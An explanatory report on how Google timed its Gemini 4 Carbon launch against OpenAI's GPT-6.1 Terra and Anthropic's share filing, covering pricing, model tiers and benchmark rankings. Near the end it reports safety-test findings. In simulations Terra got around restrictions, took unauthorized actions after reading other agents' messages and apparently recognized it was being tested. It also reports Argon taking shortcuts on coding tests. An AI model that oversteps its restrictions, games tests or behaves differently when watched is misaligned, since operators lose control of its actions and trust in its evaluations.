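# The timing of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon launch against OpenAI and Anthropic

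## How AI models are released, priced and ranked

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a large language model (a program that reads and writes text and computer code), on 28 October 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had launched GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-tier model at half its predecessor's price. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had filed publicly to sell shares the same day. On 27 October the testing firm Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking of AI models, and put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at the top. Carbon took first place from Opus 5.5 the next day, although most customers could not yet use Carbon.

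Dates this close together invite the suspicion that Google picked its moment with its rivals in view. Judging that takes some knowledge of how the companies bring models to market, what they charge, and what first place in a ranking means. The main dates are these:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half their predecessors' prices or less |
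| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, for selected users |
| 13 October | Google opens Argon to all paying customers |
| 26 October | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Terra; Anthropic files publicly for a share offering |
| 27 October | Artificial Analysis publishes version 5 of its Intelligence Index, with Claude Opus 5.5 first |
| 28 October | Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon for selected users; Carbon takes first place in the Index |
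| 10 November | Google opens Carbon to all paying customers |

An initial public offering is a company's first sale of its shares to the public, after which anyone can trade them on a stock exchange. A company that plans one in the United States must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October.

### The three companies' ranges

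Each company sells several models at once, from small and cheap to large and expensive, and a model's tier is its place in that range. Companies quote prices per million tokens. A token is a piece of text, often only part of a word. Input (the text a customer sends) and output (the text the model returns) have separate prices, so $4/$20 means $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

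OpenAI aims its smallest model, Luna, at summaries, data extraction and simple questions. Sol is for the coding and analysis that professionals do repeatedly, and Astra is for the hardest projects, according to Franzen's (2026) VentureBeat article, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. Terra, which sits between Luna and Sol, was the last of the four to reach the GPT-6 generation. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, OpenAI says a typical job for the model is reading incoming invoices and entering their details into accounting software.

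Anthropic's range has four tiers. In *Which Claude model should you build with?*, a guide on Anthropic's developer blog, Osmani (2026) recommends that developers start most work on Opus 5.5. The guide suggests moving down to Sonnet 5.5 for well-specified everyday tasks, further down to Haiku 5.5 for simple bulk work, and up to Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects or long unattended runs.

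Google's Gemini 4 models are named after chemical elements, which don't indicate a model's tier. On 28 October the family consisted of Argon and Carbon, and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* shows the same list price for both, so price didn't indicate tier at first either. Hydrogen followed on 12 November, according to *Gemini 4 Hydrogen API Pricing & Speed* (2026), and Neon on 18 November. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, a digest of company announcements, associates Carbon with advanced reasoning, Hydrogen with fast coding and Neon with the vaguer "flexible performance".

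| List price (input/output) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10/$0.50 | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | |
| $1/$5 | GPT-6.1 Terra | | |
| $1.50/$7.50 | | | Gemini 4 Hydrogen (from 12 November) |
| $2/$10 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | |
| $3/$15 | | | Gemini 4 Neon (from 18 November) |
| $4/$20 | | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| $8/$40 | | Claude Fable 5.2 (from 9 November) | |
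| $10/$50 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | |

On price, Haiku competes with Luna, Sonnet with Sol, and Carbon with Opus 5.5. At the low end, Anthropic evidently also sees Luna as Haiku's competitor, since its *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) compares the two models' test results. At the high end, Fable 5.1 cost the same as Astra until 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at a price one-fifth lower (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

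Terra had no direct counterpart. Anthropic sold nothing between Haiku and Sonnet, and Google's nearest model on 28 October was the previous-generation Gemini 3.8 Flash, at an introductory price of $0.75/$3.75. Carbon's introductory price of $2/$10 matched Sol and Sonnet for a few weeks but was still twice Terra's. Carbon would have been an odd response to a price cut two days earlier, and it was more naturally a competitor to Opus 5.5.

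### From announcement to general release

Companies often announce a model before customers can use it. A limited release gives access only to selected users, while a general release opens the model to any paying developer, business or subscriber. Google made Carbon generally available thirteen days after announcing it. In between, it gave access to selected cybersecurity defenders through a program called Fairwind, according to Franzen (2026) in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*.

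Security specialists often get access to new models first, presumably because a model that helps defenders find flaws in software can help attackers find the same flaws. Anthropic has made this separate access permanent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are one model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos is available only to members of Anthropic's trusted access programs, for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Google similarly kept a version of Carbon with fewer guardrails inside Fairwind after the general release.

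Testers can rank a model before the public can use it if they have early access. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) appeared on the day of the announcement and noted that Carbon was "not yet publicly available". Google must have given the firm early access for the results to be ready that day. Journalists sometimes get early access too, and Sam Witteveen, a VentureBeat collaborator, used it to review Carbon.

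When a company controls early access to a model, an outside firm's score has a good chance of appearing on the same day as the company's own announcement. During a limited release, ordinary customers cannot check that score against their own work.

### Paying by the token

Consumers usually pay a monthly subscription. Developers and businesses mostly reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which their own software sends requests, and there the company bills every token:

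cost = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input price) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output price)

A job that uses 1 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, spread over many requests, would cost $8 at $4/$20, the list price of Carbon and Opus 5.5. The same job would cost $4 at Carbon's introductory price and $2 at Terra's $1/$5. Output makes up a sixth of the tokens but half the cost at each of these list prices. Google Cloud bills both the visible answer and the reasoning the model does before it replies at the output rate.

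Real bills also depend on how much of the input is repeated. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, resends much of the same text at every step. Companies charge far less for input that they have stored, or cached, from an earlier request. Cached input on Carbon costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $4. If 900,000 of the million input tokens in the example came from the cache, the $8 bill on Carbon would fall to $4.58. The $2 bill on Terra, where cached input costs $0.05 per million tokens, would fall to about $1.15.

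Very long requests cost more per token. TrustList's *GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), an entry in a software directory, states that requests with more than 272,000 input tokens are billed at double the input rate and one and a half times the output rate, while customers who can wait for batch processing pay half. Haiku's price rises fivefold beyond 100,000 tokens. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, the software developer Willison (2026) therefore judged Haiku the better buy up to that length, because it matches Luna's price and has higher reported scores, but Luna much the better deal beyond it.

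### Why the list price does not give the cost of a job

Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Carbon's, but an average task in the Intelligence Index costs less with Astra ($6.24) than with Carbon ($7.76). Artificial Analysis (2026) published the cost per task for the leading models when it launched version 5 of the Index, and added Carbon's figure a day later.

| Model | List price | Cost per task |
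|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra (max) | $1/$5 | $0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | $2/$10 | $1.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | $10/$50 | $6.24 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | $4/$20 | $7.68 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | $4/$20 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | $4/$20 | $10.04 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | $10/$50 | $13.04 |

Sol costs twice as much per token as Terra but only a third more per task. Terra and Opus 5.5 differ fourfold in token price but tenfold in cost per task. OpenAI reported a cost gap of about nine times on a different test, so the pattern does not seem to be specific to the Index. Carbon's cost of $7.76 assumes the list price. The introductory discount, which ran to 30 November, would have reduced it to $3.88.

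The main reason for these gaps is that models use different amounts of text to finish the same work. Carbon and Opus 5.5 have the same list price, but Carbon used 123,000 output tokens per task and Opus 5.5 used 173,000. At $20 per million tokens, that output cost only $2.46 and $3.46, so input apparently makes up most of the cost per task. Much of that input is probably text that the agent rereads at each step, so finishing in fewer steps reduces the cost of both input and output.

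Customers can also use an effort setting to control how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Terra's settings are none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Index at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at max effort, for $10.04. Willison tried several settings when he asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The drawing took 7 seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent at low effort, while at max effort it took over five minutes and cost 3.4 cents, about 36 times as much. Osmani cautions that beyond high, raising effort by one step can cost as much as using a bigger model, and that more effort doesn't give a model knowledge or skill it lacks.

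A headline score applies to a model at one effort setting, often the most expensive one. Carbon ranked first at high effort against rivals at max, but one company's "high" may not involve less reasoning than another's "max".

Each model uses a tokenizer to cut text into tokens, and a new tokenizer can raise the bill without a change in list price by producing more tokens from the same text. Claude Platform Docs' *Claude Haiku 5.5* reports about 30% more tokens than Haiku 4.5 for the same text. Willison measured an increase of about 25% on a long prompt and called it "a hidden price increase", though Haiku's list price had dropped by 90% for shorter prompts.

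On the day of Carbon's general release, Franzen argued that buyers should worry less about token prices than about the total effort needed to finish a job, including repeated attempts and mistakes that people have to fix. Cost per task includes tokens but not the wages of the people who check and correct the results.

### What a composite index is

Artificial Analysis tests models from many companies and publishes comparisons of their quality, price and speed. Its *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* covered 586 models in mid-2026. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a composite index, a weighted average of results on separate tests (nine in version 5). A ten-point gain on a test weighted at 15% raises a model's overall score by 1.5 points, while the same gain on a test weighted at 5% raises it by half a point. When the leaders are about a point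 apart, as they were in late October, different but equally reasonable weights could reverse their order.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which explains the firm's methods, says the Index is primarily a test of English text and may not apply directly to every use. The firm measures images, speech and other languages separately. It is also confident that no other metric gives a more useful overall comparison, which is a strong claim to make about its own product. A buyer who mainly wants code written would still do better to look at the coding tests alone.

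Companies have reason to quote such an index at a launch, because readers have learned to distrust companies' own comparisons. OpenAI, for example, compared Sol with different rivals when it launched the model in September. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that, in a test of business workflows, OpenAI compared Sol at xhigh effort with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 at max effort, and stressed that Sol cost 9% as much. In a test of computer use, it compared Sol with Opus 5 at medium effort, and Sol won by 60.5% to 60.3%. In one of the coding tests, it compared Sol with Claude Fable 5. Each comparison may well be accurate, but OpenAI chose the rival and the setting separately for each test.

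An outside firm that runs the same tests on every company's models removes much of that freedom. Anthropic drew on some of an outside firm's credibility for Haiku 5.5, whose launch table opens with two of Artificial Analysis' own tests. A composite index also gives each model a single rank, which fits in a headline and which people keep citing for a while. When Carbon reached general release on 10 November, Franzen's VentureBeat report still introduced it as the model that had debuted in first place.

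## Google's late start, from September to the release of Gemini 4 Argon

When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it had not released a large model for more than seven months. It had kept adding to Flash, its line of smaller, cheaper models, while OpenAI and Anthropic replaced their best models. Google was therefore under pressure to catch up long before its rivals' announcements of 26 October.

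### A crowded September

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and about 90 minutes later OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The News International wrote in *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026) that the two companies' rivalry had rarely looked so synchronised or deliberate.

Ninety minutes is too short to prepare a launch, so OpenAI must have had both models ready. Some of its published comparisons used Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5, which also suggests that it prepared them before Opus 5.5 came out. A company can change the hour of a launch at the last minute, so OpenAI may have held a finished release until Anthropic launched, or the two companies may have chosen the same Tuesday by chance.

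Two more releases followed within a week. On 28 September Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, which entered the Intelligence Index in second place, two points behind Opus 5.5. It also used more output tokens per task than any model Artificial Analysis had previously tested, according to the firm's post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). On 29 September OpenAI replaced the seven-day-old GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point below Astra at less than a quarter of the cost per task. OpenAI had also planned a GPT-6.1 Astra but scrapped it because of security issues, according to Mills's Axios report, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026).

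Google announced Argon the next day. Rival releases were so frequent that month that the date could have looked like a reply by chance. At least nine of the 28 days from 3 to 30 September fell on the day of an OpenAI or Anthropic release or within the two days after it, so a date picked at random would have had about a one in three chance of landing that close behind a rival's release.

### How Google fell behind

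Less than a year earlier, in November 2025, Gemini had briefly overtaken its competitors, but Google soon fell behind again as Anthropic and OpenAI released new models, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). In April 2026, after Anthropic previewed its powerful Claude Mythos model, Google co-founder Sergey Brin addressed hundreds of employees and urged Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, to move faster.

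In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company's next major model, which most observers expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June. It did not, and in July Axios reported that poor morale at DeepMind was part of the reason. Pichai rejected the idea that Google was losing ground. On the day it announced Argon, Google confirmed that it no longer planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026).

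Measured from the end of June, Google was three months late in announcing a model and three and a half months late in releasing one that customers could use. A spokesperson told Reuters that Argon was larger than the earlier Pro models, so Google had dropped the June model and moved on to a bigger one rather than renaming it.

The most specific explanation for the delay comes from Reuters's August reporting, which drew on seven people familiar with Gemini's development. 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), a Chinese-language account of that reporting, gives weak coding as the main reason. By mid-August the flagship was about two months behind schedule, and it still trailed competitors at writing code in internal tests. Google was also short of TPUs, its own AI chips, and DeepMind had been in conflict over them with Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power and sells AI to businesses.

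These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but the coding explanation fits the public test results. Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only about 4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether an agent can complete technical tasks on the command line. OpenAI and Anthropic were selling coding agents to businesses, and a new flagship that could not compete with them would have drawn attention to Google's weakness in coding.

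In the months before Argon's release, Reuters noted, Google moved from promoting Gemini's advanced capabilities to promoting its low cost. That argument was sensible because Google's newest models were all small, but it became harder to make after OpenAI halved its prices on 22 September.

### New leadership at DeepMind

On 5 August, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google's AI lab, DeepMind, and became the lab's chairman and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Pichai, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

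Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, four well-known researchers and engineers, left Google on the same day to found a company called Discovery Loop. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Dean and Vinyals had co-led Gemini. A third co-lead, Noam Shazeer, had already gone to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had gone to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell 4% to 5% on the news.

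Alphabet gave no reason for the timing of the changes. In his memo to staff, Hassabis linked his new role to the approach of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas. Some people who had worked with him told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google, but allies inside the company rejected that criticism. Senior leaders in Google Cloud welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment because they expected him to steer Gemini towards products, according to a source in Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026).

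Argon was well under way before the reshuffle and appeared eight weeks after it, so the dates give little reason to credit the new management. Kavukcuoglu had overseen Gemini's development for more than a year before his promotion, which also makes him partly responsible for the delay. In his memo of 5 August, Hassabis had already described Gemini 4 as an unreleased model that was making great progress. The reshuffle may still have settled quarrels over chips and priorities.

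### The announcement of 30 September

*Gemini 4 Argon*, the announcement signed by Kavukcuoglu (2026), describes a model for coding, office work and cyber defense that was "rolling out soon". Google gave it first to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and set no date for anyone else. API customers would pay $2/$10. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive consumer plan, would get access next.

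Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release, so further testing, by Google or by others, may have determined when Argon could go on general sale. Announcing a model takes much less preparation. Tulsee Doshi, who heads Gemini products at DeepMind, told Axios that Google's employees had been using the model for weeks, many of them on their hardest coding and research problems. Google could therefore probably have announced it a week earlier or later.

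Google's claims were fairly modest for a launch. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company saw Argon as "comparable to" Astra and Opus on key coding and cybersecurity tests. In Google's own figures, Argon beat both models on several tests but trailed on others, including two of the four coding tests. According to Schenck, its clearest win was on a test of long legal assignments.

Bloomberg reported the same day, citing anonymous sources, that some employees had found Argon lacking in internal testing. Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate. Neither Doshi's account nor Bloomberg's includes a measurement, and both can be true, since thousands of people may use a model and disagree about it.

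On the day of the announcement, Artificial Analysis gave Argon a score of 53 on its Intelligence Index, level with Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concluded that Google was again one of the top three AI labs. Anthropic was still clearly ahead, with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 56 for Sonnet 5.5.

Argon's results were uneven. It came first on AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests in the Index, with 78% against 71% for Sonnet 5.5. It scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 53 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but below Sonnet 5.5 (64%), Opus 5.5 (60%) and Astra (59%). On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, it met 65% of the listed requirements, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded, but did less well on the quality of its analysis and presentation.

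Argon also behaved unusually when it did not know something. Its hallucination rate was 15%, compared with 51% for Astra and 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol. That rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so it has to be read together with accuracy, which was 50% for Argon and 63% for Astra. Out of 100 questions, the two models would do roughly as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
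|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7 or 8 | 42 or 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 |

Artificial Analysis gave the two models almost the same combined score on this test, 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra. Astra would be more useful to someone who checks every answer. Someone who can't check would probably be safer with Argon, but would get "I don't know" as an answer more than twice as often.

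Argon was cheaper to run than Astra only because of its introductory discount. An average task in the Index cost $1.99 at the introductory price, about 60% of Astra's $3.26. At the list price of $4/$20, it would cost $3.98, about a fifth more than with Astra. Argon's tokens were cheaper, but it used 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point lower in the Index, was far cheaper than either.

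### General release on 13 October

Google opened Argon to paying customers thirteen days after announcing it, and later left the same interval between Carbon's announcement and general release. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that Google routinely released models at a set interval after announcing them, so the choice of announcement date largely determined the release date.

Access was wider than the September plan had implied. Developers and businesses got Argon through Google's API. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan got it in the Gemini app and in Search's AI Mode on the same day as Ultra subscribers. Only Ultra subscribers could use it in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Google also expanded the Fairwind program to hundreds more partners, who received a version without the cybersecurity guardrails.

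The introductory price of $2/$10 was now due to end on 30 November, after which the list price of $4/$20 would apply. Cached input cost 95% less. For its first seven weeks on general sale, Argon therefore cost the same per token as the mid-tier models GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, although Google presented it as a competitor to Astra and Opus.

Reuters described the release as Google "seeking to regain ground" against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays and a leadership shakeup. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes the report at length. The phrase is Reuters's own description, not a statement by Google. It supports the view that Google wanted to catch up, but it isn't evidence that Google chose 13 October with a particular rival's announcement in mind.

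Google's post that day ended by calling Argon "just the beginning" and promising the rest of the Gemini 4 family, according to the news summary *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). Anyone following the company, including its competitors, knew two weeks before Carbon that more Gemini 4 models were coming, but not when.

### First in one ranking and sixth in another

Google's most prominent claim on 13 October was that Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which tests models on finance, coding, law and tax work. The claim was correct, but the lead was narrow, with 68.90 points for Argon and 67.04 for Sonnet 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026). The site is machine-run and used an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, as its judge, so its verdicts deserve some caution, but anyone can check its counts against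 Google's post.

The results table that Google published with the claim did not include Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic had released fifteen days earlier and which was the runner-up on both the Vals Index and the Intelligence Index. The table compared Argon with three other models that Google had chosen itself, as OpenAI had done for Sol. The Stochastic Parrot counted Argon alone in first place on 13 of 19 rows, tied on one and behind on five. Mashable counted 18 results and 14 top scores, and agreed on the five that Argon lost. Google had produced Argon's figures itself on ten of the rows.

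Two weeks later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis published version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which placed Argon sixth with 50 points, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is consistent with Argon's Vals Index ranking, mainly because the two indexes test different work. The Vals Index concentrates on commercial fields, where Argon was strong. It led AutomationBench-AA and did very well on legal assignments. Half of the Intelligence Index's weight goes to science and general knowledge, and Argon was weaker than Astra on factual knowledge. AutomationBench-AA, Argon's best test, makes up only 5% of version 5.

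Argon's low position was partly due to the new version of the Intelligence Index. When Google made its claim, the index was on version 4.3.2, and Argon still had 53 points.

| Intelligence Index score | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 52 | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 53 | 50 |

Scores from different versions are not on the same scale, so Argon's drop from 53 to 50 doesn't mean it got worse. The gaps between models are more informative. Argon was level with Astra in the old version and seven points behind it in the new one, apparently without any change to either model.

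A new coding test accounts for some of this. In FrontierCode 2.0, a model changes the code of a real software project, and its score depends on whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. 杨 (2026) reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that Argon scored 25.7%, slightly less than the 28% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much lower-ranked Chinese model that anyone can download. The test carries 15% of the index's weight, so it contributed fewer than 4 of Argon's 50 points. Argon averaged about 54 on the other tests. At least in this kind of coding, Argon still showed in October the weakness that had reportedly delayed Google's flagship in the summer.

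Which ranking was more useful depended on the user. A law firm choosing a model in mid-October had good reason to look at the Vals Index first, while a research laboratory or a software company had better reason to look at the Intelligence Index. Google's general claim that Argon outperformed "other frontier models" was much harder to defend than its specific claim about the Vals Index, because Anthropic's two best-ranked models were ahead of Argon in the Intelligence Index even before version 5.

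### Early use

Most of the early evidence about Argon in use comes from Google itself. Its engineers who used Argon in Antigravity submitted over 35% more agent-written code and had to withdraw changes almost a third less often. The Chrome team used the model to separate the core handling of web pages from an old folder of about 6 million lines of code, and finished months of restructuring in weeks. Argon also made xTB, a quantum chemistry program, run 2.3 times as fast.

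The fall in withdrawn changes is the more persuasive of the first two figures, because more code is not necessarily better code. Neither figure compares Argon with a rival's model. If Google's engineers had previously relied on older Gemini models, which were weak at agentic work, a large improvement would be unsurprising. A company already using Opus 5.5 or Astra could not assume it would gain by switching.

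Google also reported outside uses. The security company Wiz used Argon to find a flaw that exposed a master key and gave administrator access. Researchers at Gamow Labs used it to locate a chromosomal rearrangement that routine software had missed for years. A Google team working with Professor Matt Landreman found new counterexamples to Grad's conjecture, which concerns the magnetic confinement of plasma in fusion research. Google selected these achievements, which show that Argon could do such work but not how often it failed or whether a competing model would have done the same.

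Google also reported safety results at the launch. It said that prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material that an agent reads, succeeded 0.7% of the time in one test, and that Argon tried to take shortcuts on 2% of coding tests. These figures may matter more than a point or two in a ranking to businesses that let agents handle their email or code.

Usage in the first weeks would be a poor guide to demand. Google was selling Argon at half price, had made it available to existing subscribers in the Gemini app and Search, and was offering 10,000 scientists six months of its highest Antigravity usage tier for free, so usage could grow quickly without Google taking any customers from OpenAI or Anthropic. Rapid growth over an earlier Gemini launch would be equally ambiguous, since it would not show how many people stayed, what they paid or how large the starting number was.

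By 19 November Google had replaced Argon, its main consumer model, with Gemini 4 Neon in the Gemini app (Constantin 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*). This was about five weeks after subscribers first got access to Argon, and the introductory price had not yet expired.

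## OpenAI's half-price GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026, thirteen days after Gemini 4 Argon went on general sale. Google had made most customers wait two weeks for Argon, but OpenAI opened Terra to developers and several kinds of paying ChatGPT subscriber immediately. Terra cost $1/$5, half the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's previous mid-tier model, and a tenth of the price of GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI，新模型价格砍半* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, treats the price as the main point of the launch.

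### What OpenAI halved

Customers had to switch to GPT-6.1 Terra to get the lower price. The older GPT-5.6 Terra still had a list price of $2/$12 the day after the launch, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026). Switching may take little programming, but a business that relies on a model would normally want to test the replacement first.

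OpenAI described Terra's standard prices as 50% lower than those of both GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Against Sol, the next model up, that is exact for input, cached input and output alike. Against the old Terra it is an understatement:

| Price per million tokens | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.00 | $1.00 | 50% |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.05 | 75% |
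| Output | $12.00 | $5.00 | 58% |

A job with 1 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $4.40 with the old model and $2 with the new one, a saving of 55%. If 900,000 of the input tokens came from the cache, the cost would fall from $2.78 to about $1.15, a saving of 59%. Putting text into the cache costs more than ordinary input, and TrustList gives rates of $1.25 per million tokens for 30 minutes and $2.50 for 12 hours. At those rates, an agent would recover the extra cost by reusing the text once within 30 minutes or twice within 12 hours.

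Customers who want faster answers pay double, which brings Terra to $2/$10, the same as Sol at normal speed. ChatGPT subscriptions did not get cheaper, but OpenAI said the same usage allowance would cover more tasks with the new Terra than with the old one.

### A model for operating computers

OpenAI built Terra largely for computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen. A program sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with an instruction such as a click or text to type, and the program carries it out and sends a new screenshot. OpenAI suggests video editing, among other uses. Terra accepts text and images but returns only text, so it presumably edits video by operating other software.

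Even a simple form can take many such exchanges, so price, speed and the discount on cached input matter more here than for a chatbot that answers a question once. OpenAI's other suggested uses are also mostly routine office work, such as drafting proposals, interpreting technical drawings and matching product photos to catalogue entries. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, Wheatley (2026) describes the model as a compromise for work that doesn't need Sol.

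### Test results

OpenAI's main evidence for Terra's computer skills was Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks. In one task, the model has to build a 3D model of a building from an architect's drawings. In another, it goes through an animated film and logs each shot with its time code, for use by a restoration team. At medium effort, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 15 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra at about a third of the cost.

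The lower cost doesn't necessarily mean that Terra worked more efficiently. The price cuts alone could explain the two-thirds saving if the agent reread enough stored text, because output became 58% cheaper and cached input 75% cheaper. The gain in speed is clearer, since Terra took less than a third of the time that Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol needed on the tested tasks.

OpenAI also said that Terra performed about as well as Astra, which costs ten times as much per token, on this exam. OpenAI's cheaper models had done surprisingly well on Agents' Last Exam before. In July the company reported that GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest model at the time, outperformed Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic's most expensive tier, at nearly 99% lower cost per task. Either small models are better at professional work than their prices suggest, or the exam tests something that OpenAI's models are particularly good at,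 so the result doesn't establish that Terra can replace Astra for other kinds of work.

The coding results support that caution. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests technical command-line tasks, Terra solved 50.3% at max effort, up from 21.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Astra had scored 59% and Argon 57% in Artificial Analysis' tests. Those scores may not be strictly comparable with OpenAI's, but the order agrees with the company's advice to use GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra for the most complex coding.

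Terra also made far fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Terra on an internal OpenAI test. At low effort its error rate was 16.7%, against 53.6% for the old model. At max effort it was 4.3%, 18 points lower than the old model's, according to 최 (2026), in *오픈AI, API 가격 50% 낮춘 'GPT-6.1 테라' 공개*. That puts the old model's rate at max effort at about 22%, so the new model made fewer errors at low effort than the old one did at max. Customers who switch to low effort could save more that way than from the price cut, because low effort usually costs much less. The error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, since OpenAI chose prompts that cause mistakes.

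The safety results were less reassuring. In nearly 30% of simulated runs, Terra got around restrictions and completed tasks using unauthorized methods, Wheatley reports. It took unauthorized actions in 13.75% of cases after it came across messages from other AI agents. Such simulations often put a model under unusual pressure, so these figures are not estimates of how often Terra would misbehave in routine work such as entering invoices. OpenAI's researchers also found evidence that the model recognized it was being tested, which makes the results a less reliable guide to its behavior elsewhere. A model that can click through a company's accounts can do more damage by ignoring a restriction than one that only writes text.

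최 adds that Terra reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. Google had given Argon to cybersecurity defenders first, but OpenAI released Terra to ordinary customers on the first day.

### Price cuts since July

GPT-6.1 Terra's half price was the latest in a series of OpenAI price cuts that began less than a month after GPT-5.6 came out. On 30 July, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) announced cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Sol's price stayed the same until August, when OpenAI cut it by more than 20%. These cuts applied automatically to models already on sale, but from September the lower prices came with new models.

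| Date (2026) | Model | New price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20/$1.20 | 80% lower |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2/$12 | 20% lower |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4/$20 | More than 20% lower |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10/$0.50 | 50% lower for input and 58% for output than GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | 50% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2/$10 | Same as GPT-6 Sol, but cached input 50% lower |
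| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1/$5 | 50% lower for input and 58% for output than GPT-5.6 Terra |

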